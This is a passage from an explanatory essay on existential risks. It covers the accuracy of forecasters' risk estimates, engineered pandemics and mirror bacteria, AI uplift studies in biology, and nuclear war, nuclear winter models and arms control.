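By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate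 than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

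Some participants doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter, and these results weaken that reason for trusting the superforecasters' low figure for AI. They don't show that the experts' 3 per cent is correct, because someone can predict the speed of progress well and still be wrong about whether the technology would kill everyone. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the short-run scores do little to help choose between the two groups.

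### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some estimates come from a calculation rather than a poll, and these can look much more secure than they are. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might not fit the problem, or someone might have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability has two parts:

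**P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that one such calculation in a thousand is seriously flawed, and that the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand. The possibility that the calculation is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

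Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a collider disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. This doesn't make the collider dangerous, because the overall probability of disaster also depends on how likely one would be if the safety argument were wrong. A second, independent safety argument can make a disaster very unlikely even in that case.

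The same reasoning applies to very low forecasts. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. If there were a 1 per cent chance that they had misunderstood the problem, and a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in that case, the overall risk would be about eleven in a million.

High estimates can be wrong too, but correcting them usually means lowering them. If an argument puts a risk at 10 per cent but has an even chance of being worthless, and the estimate without it would be 0.1 per cent, the overall estimate is about 5 per cent. Doubt about models is therefore a reason to raise extremely small estimates by large factors, but not generally a reason to raise large ones.

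### The case against the numbers

Sceptics object first that nobody has a track record of predicting existential catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the difficulty as slow feedback and a lack of good short-term proxies. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 per cent will probably never learn whether 0.01 per cent would have been a better estimate, because humanity would be expected to survive under either figure.

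The people who answer are also unusual, so their median estimate isn't the view of scientists in general. In 2013 Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century fairly typical "among those who have examined the issue", but people who think the danger is negligible seldom spend years examining it. Readers of the tournament report noted that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and that half of the experts dropped out. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. None of this shows that the estimates are too high, because people may join a movement after concluding that the danger is real.

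Estimates can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" than when asked for a percentage. The likely cause is anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the numbers a question brings to mind. One of the institute's employees thought that this affected experts and superforecasters less, since they had thought about the subject or were used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times weaker for them, it would still change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

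People can also anchor on published figures. Ord told his readers that his estimates were meant to show the right order of magnitude and should not be treated as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people could anchor on them anyway. An Australian politician repeated Ord's one-in-six estimate in a speech, which led a data scientist to ask in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) where such a specific number came from.

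Repetition can also make one guess look like several. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* supports a range of 5 to 19 per cent with the 2008 poll, a magazine article that used the same poll, and the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. The Stern Review assumed a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent for its economic model, which compounds to 9.5 per cent over a century.

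Breaking a forecast into steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't remove the guesswork. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the chance that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than about a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. As Hadshar sets out, he multiplied four probabilities:

**0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135**

If the probability of every step were 15 percentage points lower, the answer would be 4 per cent, and if it were 15 points higher, 33 per cent. Few people could be confident that their guess about such a step was accurate to within 15 points.

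Critics who examine Ord's reasoning can reach very different estimates. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, reassessed the risks from AI and pandemics. Hadshar lists Fodor's figure for AI as 0.0005 per cent, while Ord's is 20,000 times as high.

### What the numbers can still do

The objections do little to weaken the comparison between natural hazards and new technology. The limit on natural extinction risk comes from fossils rather than opinion, and every group in the table puts the total risk far above it. The superforecasters gave the lowest estimate, 1 per cent, which is still more than eighty times the 0.01 per cent per century that the record of the genus Homo suggests.

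Rankings among the newer hazards are less secure. Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all put AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction or existential catastrophe, as did respondents to the 2008 poll. The estimates conflict on engineered pandemics, which Ord considers 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters consider about a seventh as dangerous. A funder choosing between those two hazards should look at the arguments about each instead of relying on either ratio.

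Some practical choices don't require agreement on the probability. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the hazards, both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of eight. Hadshar suggests they may have seen work on AI as underfunded.

Funders can also use these estimates to check how much a decision depends on which one they accept. Suppose a project would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk that AI kills everyone, and consider only the 8 billion people alive today. The project would save 24,000 lives in expectation at the experts' estimate of 3 per cent, about 3,000 at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and four at Fodor's 0.0005 per cent. If it costs $1 million, it looks excellent on the first two estimates and poor on the third. Its funder therefore needs a reason to reject Fodor's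 figure, but doesn't need to settle the dispute between the experts and the superforecasters.

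## Could a pandemic or biotechnology end humanity's prospects?

Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 330 times his estimate for natural ones, so the case for treating disease as an existential risk is mostly about engineered pandemics. These start when a germ that someone altered or made in a laboratory is released in an attack or by accident, whereas natural pandemics start with a germ that evolved in humans or other animals.

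### The record of natural disease

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, and perhaps a tenth of the world's. Europe's population recovered within about two centuries. The influenza of 1918 and 1919 killed over 3 per cent of the world's population, according to 80,000 Hours. By 1930 the world had more people than before the influenza. COVID-19 killed 21 million people, about 0.3 per cent of the world's population. If three plagues in a row each killed half of humanity, a billion people would still be alive.

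The worst known losses followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, where new diseases, war and forced labour may have killed up to 90 per cent of the population in little more than a century, though many peoples survived.

Sceptics explain this record partly by noting that a germ usually spreads through living hosts, so one that kills very fast has less time to infect others. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains took over within a few years because rabbits that lived longer passed on more virus. The survivors' offspring were also more resistant, and rabbit numbers rose again.

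Isolation protects people too. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa turned ships away, and nobody there died of the influenza. Western Samoa, a short voyage away, let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. Isolated groups today include staff at Antarctic research stations, crews at sea, and peoples in the Amazon and the Indian Ocean who have almost no contact with outsiders.

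Deadlier germs do tend to spread less, but there are exceptions. HIV kills almost everyone who goes untreated, yet it has spread across the world because it takes years to do so. A germ that can live in several species can also persist after wiping out one of them. A fungus that infects amphibians has wiped out about 90 species, partly because it persists in hardier animals and keeps infecting the last members of vulnerable species. Evolution also takes time to favour milder strains, and the myxoma virus killed most of the rabbits in many districts before that happened. Someone who designs a germ could also choose traits that evolution would not favour.

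The better argument against extinction is that some groups of people could isolate themselves. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost every group before any could isolate itself, or survive in the environment until they came out. No known human disease has come close to either. But a few thousand survivors might be unable to rebuild, as might the survivors of a nuclear war.

### Design, accidents and cheaper tools

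We can't judge the risk from engineered germs by humanity's long record of survival. 80,000 Hours worries about a virus as contagious as the 1918 influenza but deadlier. It also contrasts biology with nuclear weapons, which require huge factories and rare materials that governments can monitor. The tools of biology are spreading and getting cheaper. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later. In 2006, journalists at *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA by mail order.

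Laboratories can release dangerous germs by accident. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer and the last person known to have died of the disease. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus in their laboratories, and the Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, which suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 began with an accident. The confirmed cases involved natural germs, and a similar mistake with a more dangerous germ could do far more harm.

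The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The programme prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for military use. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat until 1992.

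Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, scientists and a leader who expected the end of the world. In the early 1990s it tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons but killed nobody with either. The anthrax its members sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 they released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

These cases are somewhat reassuring. States can make terrible weapons but have little reason to use one that would also kill their own people, and the few groups that might want mass death have lacked the skill to make such weapons. The cases are less reassuring about accidents, which don't depend on motive, and will become less reassuring overall if the skill becomes easier to get.

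### Does AI supply the missing skill?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also help beginners do laboratory work. Earlier studies had mostly asked people to plan or look things up, and the few with hands-on work were small or short.

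The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. Participants used a harmless virus and worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

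On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent), but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with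 AI also tended to get further through the steps even when they did not finish.

The chat records show that the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and that beginners could not easily tell, which may explain why strong test scores did not carry over. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, people with more practice at using AI, or newer models. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would hinder a real attacker.

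Developers were more cautious about the same generation of models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In its own test, people who wrote plans with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people who used only the internet. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Companies use these ratings to decide which safeguards to apply, not to estimate how likely an attack is.

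### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, and nobody has made one, but some researchers had begun early work towards doing so.

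In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, called for nobody to do so. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain that immune systems depend heavily on the shapes of molecules to recognise germs, and experiments show that mirror proteins often fail to trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and immune defences clear them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. They might also spread through soil and water like an invasive species, because the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them.

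If this analysis is right, mirror bacteria would escape both limits on natural disease. They would not need human hosts to spread, so killing people would not slow them. People on an isolated island would be safe only until the bacteria arrived in soil, water or animals, and crops might be dying too. New antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and fields, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could deploy them across whole ecosystems. This makes mirror bacteria the clearest case in biology of a permanent loss.

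The evidence is still indirect. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that the technical report behind the warning uses "may" and "possible" hundreds of times, and that nobody knows how infectious or deadly mirror bacteria would be. The bacteria would also find fewer nutrients they could use, although Adamala and colleagues reply that many common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. According to KZ24's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers also cautioned that reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but make it worse at infecting cells.

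A ban makes sense despite these doubts because it would sacrifice little. The main practical use of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules for long-lasting drugs, and chemists could make those molecules in other ways. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reaches the same view and repeats the estimate that the capability is at least a decade away.

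Several institutions responded to the warning. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris discussed it in June 2025. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund work to create mirror organisms. In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges as a first step towards regulation. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risk from mirror molecules low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

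In July 2026 RAND, an American research institute, published a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. RAND advises the United States to approach China first, since an agreement among allies alone could provoke a race. It also reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, but the scientists behind the 2024 warning told The Biologist (*Danger in the mirror*) that they did not believe anyone was still actively pursuing mirror bacteria.

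The United States acted the same month. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that makes a germ more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society, expressly including the creation of mirror organisms. An independent body must review borderline projects. Researchers who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

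The policy can't stop privately funded research, which, according to its text, would take further legislation. It also generally permits work done purely on computers, although a new group of officials will monitor AI in biology. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers. That matters because much of the same research helps to produce vaccines.

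### What protection works, and who pays for it?

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many of the largest have done so voluntarily since 2009. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that screening software missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Buyers can also avoid screening by ordering from a company that doesn't do it, so its value depends largely on every seller taking part.

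Wastewater can reveal an outbreak before patients reach a hospital. In 2013 Israeli health officials found poliovirus in sewage and vaccinated about a million children, and no child became paralysed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in San Diego found new variants in wastewater up to two weeks before patient tests did. But most programmes test only for known germs. Detecting an unfamiliar one would require routinely sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and produces results that are harder to interpret.

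Protective equipment works against almost any airborne germ, including unidentified ones. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles, though its protection depends on how well it fits and whether people wear it. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, a campaign that gave out surgical masks reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 11 per cent, although fewer than half of people wore them properly. This benefit was modest, but in a far deadlier pandemic essential workers would have good reason to wear reusable respirators all day, and a government could stockpile them cheaply.

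Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps protect people without requiring them to do anything. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Untreated air infected 35 per cent of the animals, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. The evidence from offices, schools and homes is thinner, since people also catch diseases elsewhere. Equipping a large share of buildings would also be expensive.

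Respirators and clean air would help against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, so their usefulness doesn't depend on predicting the next threat. None of the four measures would do much against mirror bacteria established in the soil, so prevention in that case means agreeing not to build them.

Pandemic preparedness as a whole isn't a tiny field. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on it, and that poorer countries needed $10.5 billion a year more in international funding than they were getting. The International Monetary Fund projected that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, which is more than ten times the cost of providing that extra funding for a hundred years.

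Work on the most extreme risks gets far less money. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The treaty has only a handful of staff, who have no power to inspect laboratories. The equivalent body for chemical weapons has about 500 staff and carries out inspections around the world. The small budget is only part of the weakness, because more money would not by itself make governments accept inspections.

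The case for spending more doesn't depend on extinction. If a pandemic that kills 800 million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, more than malaria causes. Governments therefore have their own reasons to pay for vaccines and hospitals, so a donor who wants to reduce existential risk should look for what governments leave out. Respirator stockpiles, detection of unknown germs and diplomacy on mirror life fit that description better than general preparedness, because they matter most in disasters too rare or extreme for ordinary health budgets.

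## Could nuclear war cause a permanent loss?

In the main models of a large nuclear war, most of the victims starve, many of them in countries that no bomb hit, and roughly a billion people survive. Such a war would be the worst event in history, but whether it would also be an existential catastrophe depends largely on what the survivors could rebuild.

### From explosion to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city kills people with blast, heat and radiation, and starts fires over a wide area. If enough material burns, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air sucks in wind from all sides and carries smoke high into the atmosphere. Rain soon washes out soot below about 12 kilometres. It doesn't rain in the stratosphere, higher up, and sunlight heats the dark particles there so that they rise further and spread around the world. The soot blocks some of the sunlight, so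 temperatures and rainfall drop and crops fail.

Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty weapons of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and assumed that the fires produce 5 million tonnes of soot. In their model, the soot in the stratosphere takes 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier models. About a third would therefore remain after a decade, rather than 8 to 21 per cent. Mills and colleagues also calculated that populated areas would lose 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone that shields them from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, a 2026 paper, estimates that this ozone loss would cause thousands of extra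 skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, far fewer than the deaths from famine.

A war between the United States and Russia could produce thirty times as much soot. The science magazine Eos reports simulations of a full nuclear winter in which the world is nearly 10°C colder than normal after two or three years, with 75 per cent less sunlight and 58 per cent less rain and snow. The last ice age was only about 5°C colder than today.

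*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) summarises work from 2022 in which Robock, Xia and others combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between Russia and the United States with its allies.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
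|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. They assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat half the grain now grown for livestock, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive and gives the rest none. Robock and colleagues estimated in their 2026 article that the largest war would cause about 6 billion famine deaths.

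Other assumptions about how people would respond give very different results. With 47 million tonnes of soot, crops would yield about half their usual calories, but everyone could survive if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. With 150 million tonnes, crop calories would fall by about 90 per cent, and sharing would not be enough. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) cites research suggesting that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. People could move crops to warmer places, farm seaweed, and grow protein from microbes in tanks. But exporting countries restricted sales to protect their own people during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, a far smaller shock, and many more would probably do so after a nuclear war.

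The models also leave out fallout and the loss of fertiliser, transport and public order, so Robock and colleagues think the models probably underestimate the harm.

### How much soot would rise?

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, dispute the amount of soot that would reach the stratosphere. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. None of their simulations of the same 100-weapon war produced a nuclear winter. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot 9 to 13 kilometres up, they got much the same cooling as the earlier studies. But when they also simulated the fires, these produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres.

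The two groups therefore disagree much more about fires than about climate. Robock and others objected that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped the simulations too soon. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos researchers added runs with different amounts of fuel and defended the wind speed and the length of the simulations. They accepted that the effect of clouds needed more research and that their simulated fires had not become firestorms, but argued that firestorms were unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

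Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, found that the effect on climate depended heavily on how much fuel burned. If 10 kilograms burned on each square metre, weather quickly removed the soot and the average global climate did not change. If 160 kilograms per square metre burned in 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth for about four years. Wagman's team worked at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, so researchers in this dispute do not split neatly by employer.

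*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) argues that university scientists have tended to predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while weapons scientists have tended to doubt it. Severe cooling would make a first strike dangerous even for the country that launched it, so the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer. So do their many critics who favour disarmament. These motives are a reason for outsiders to repeat the calculations, but Jehn notes that this is difficult because the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available. Jehn adds that many of the studies predicting severe cooling rely on the same few climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

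Congress asked the US National Academies to review the question. Their *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) concludes that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the response of society, and is especially large for fires and human behaviour. The committee ran no models of its own and did not declare either group right. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The largest has fewer than half the 4,400 weapons in the table's worst case. That case would take more warheads than all nuclear states together had deployed in January 2026, though less than half of their military stockpiles. A war that large is possible but close to the upper limit, so 5 billion deaths is not the expected result of nuclear war in general. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

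### What would make the loss permanent?

If the largest war in the table killed 360 million people directly and 5.3 billion through hunger, about a billion would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1800. Many of the survivors would be in the southern hemisphere. In the 2022 calculations, Australia could still feed its people, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries.

Fallout would probably not kill everyone who survived the explosions. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a lecture by Brian Toon, one of the first scientists to study nuclear winter, puts deaths from fallout at about a tenth of those from explosions. It also describes a similar but more extreme darkening caused by an asteroid 66 million years ago, when about 75 per cent of known species died out. That is a reason not to rule out human extinction, but people can store food, fish,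 burn fuel for warmth and move to places where crops still grow. 80,000 Hours considers a winter severe enough to kill everyone very unlikely, but warns that the models could be wrong.

The strongest reason to expect recovery is that survivors of a nuclear war would still have books, metal tools, domesticated crops and a general knowledge of what is possible. Their ancestors invented farming independently in several parts of the world without either books or metal tools. Hiroshima's trams ran again within three days of the bombing, and by the late 1950s the city had more people than before the war. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and after a global war there might be nobody to send help.

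One obstacle to rebuilding industry after a nuclear war is that people have already burned much of the easily mined coal that fuelled the first industrial revolution. A second might be slower and more expensive, but it would still be possible. Large surface mines remain, hydroelectric dams can last for decades, and some Brazilian ironworks still use charcoal. Survivors could also take steel, copper and aluminium from ruined cities instead of mining ore.

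Survivors could also lose knowledge. Libraries all over the world hold the principles of chemistry and engineering, but no manual contains everything that workers in a chip factory know. Modern industry might take generations to return, but that delay would not be a permanent loss.

Nuclear war could do more lasting damage by leaving worse institutions behind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause food, water, power and financial systems to fail together, overwhelming governments when people most need them. Hungry and frightened people might accept rulers who promise order, and those rulers might keep their emergency powers permanently.

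War could also make a later catastrophe more likely. Rival states that no longer trusted each other might rush to build engineered germs or powerful AI. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one first. But war could also make a later catastrophe less likely. The Second World War led governments to create the United Nations, and a ruined economy would slow dangerous research. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be greater.

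Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century is 10 per cent. If it happens, suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone dies, a 1 per cent chance that survivors never rebuild, and a 2 per cent chance that the war leads to some other existential catastrophe later. The total existential risk is then:

**0.10 × (0.001 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.0031, or about 0.3 per cent**

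Nearly two thirds of this comes from the indirect route, and only about 3 per cent from immediate extinction. Yet if the war kills 5 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 500 million. Many effective altruists therefore rank nuclear war near the top as a global catastrophe but well below AI and engineered pandemics as an existential risk. Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars leads to the same ranking, provided the survivors recover.

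### How likely is a nuclear war?

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders resolved to attack if one of their spy planes was shot down over Cuba. According to 80,000 Hours, one was shot down the next day, but President Kennedy held back. Some Soviet commanders on the island had authority to use nuclear weapons against an invasion. American ships also dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to surface. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree. The crew's accounts conflict over how close they came to firing it.

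On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and because he considered the satellite system new and unreliable. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov could not have ordered a counterattack, but if he had endorsed the warning, his superiors would have had only minutes to judge it.

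Whether such events show that nuclear war is likely depends on how close each one came, though people often treat them as proof. Suppose there have been ten near misses in the 77 years since a second country tested a bomb. If each had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a war, the chance of avoiding war all ten times was 90 per cent, and near misses at the same rate would give about a 12 per cent risk of war per century. If each had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding war was 11 per cent, and the risk per century would be about 94 per cent. The absence of war favours the 1 per cent estimate over the 20 per cent estimate by about eight to one, but it doesn't rule out the higher one.

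The count of ten is a guess, because governments keep many incidents secret. A false alarm that someone catches may also show that the safeguards work. The world of 1962 is a poor guide to today's, which has nine nuclear states but also direct lines between leaders for use in a crisis.

### Arsenals, treaties and AI at the end of 2026

The world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. The total fell by 54 in a year only because countries dismantled old weapons, and the number available for military use rose from 9,614 to 9,745. Russia and the United States own about 86 per cent of all warheads. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles at high alert (cited in Global Issues, *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones*, 2026).

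New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections to verify compliance. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relies on the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and says it got no answer. The United States wants China in any new agreement, and Russia wants to count British and French weapons. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to reach agreement for the third time in a row.

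On 20 November, the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying that a meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders in China could be a starting point. He saw no grounds for saying formal talks would begin soon.

Governments may find it easier to agree on AI. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relays a report that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is easy to make, since no government is likely to want a machine to start a war. But it may not cover AI that analyses warning data before a person sees it. That software might catch errors like the one in 1983, but it might also report a false alarm with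 such high confidence that the next officer in Petrov's position believes it.

### What could more money achieve?

Governments give nuclear weapons a lot of attention. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that the nine nuclear states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Supporters of deterrence would count this as spending to prevent war, while critics think much of it makes war more likely. Private donors spend perhaps $30 million a year on reducing the danger. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide close to half of this private funding, but it announced in 2021 that it would leave the field because it had found no clear route to its main goal of ending the production of material for bombs. Its departure makes the field more neglected, though its reason for leaving is evidence that progress is hard.

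Arms control has the best record. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has fewer than a fifth as many today. Robock and colleagues credit research on nuclear winter with helping to persuade Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to make cuts. Donors can pay for technical work and unofficial meetings that make a treaty easier to negotiate when leaders become willing. Even deep cuts would leave a serious danger, since, according to the table, 500 weapons are enough to cause 2.5 billion deaths from famine.

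Better crisis communication costs little and doesn't require countries to give up weapons. Reliable hotlines and advance notice of missile tests reduce the chance that one side misreads the other, although a hotline only helps if the other side answers.

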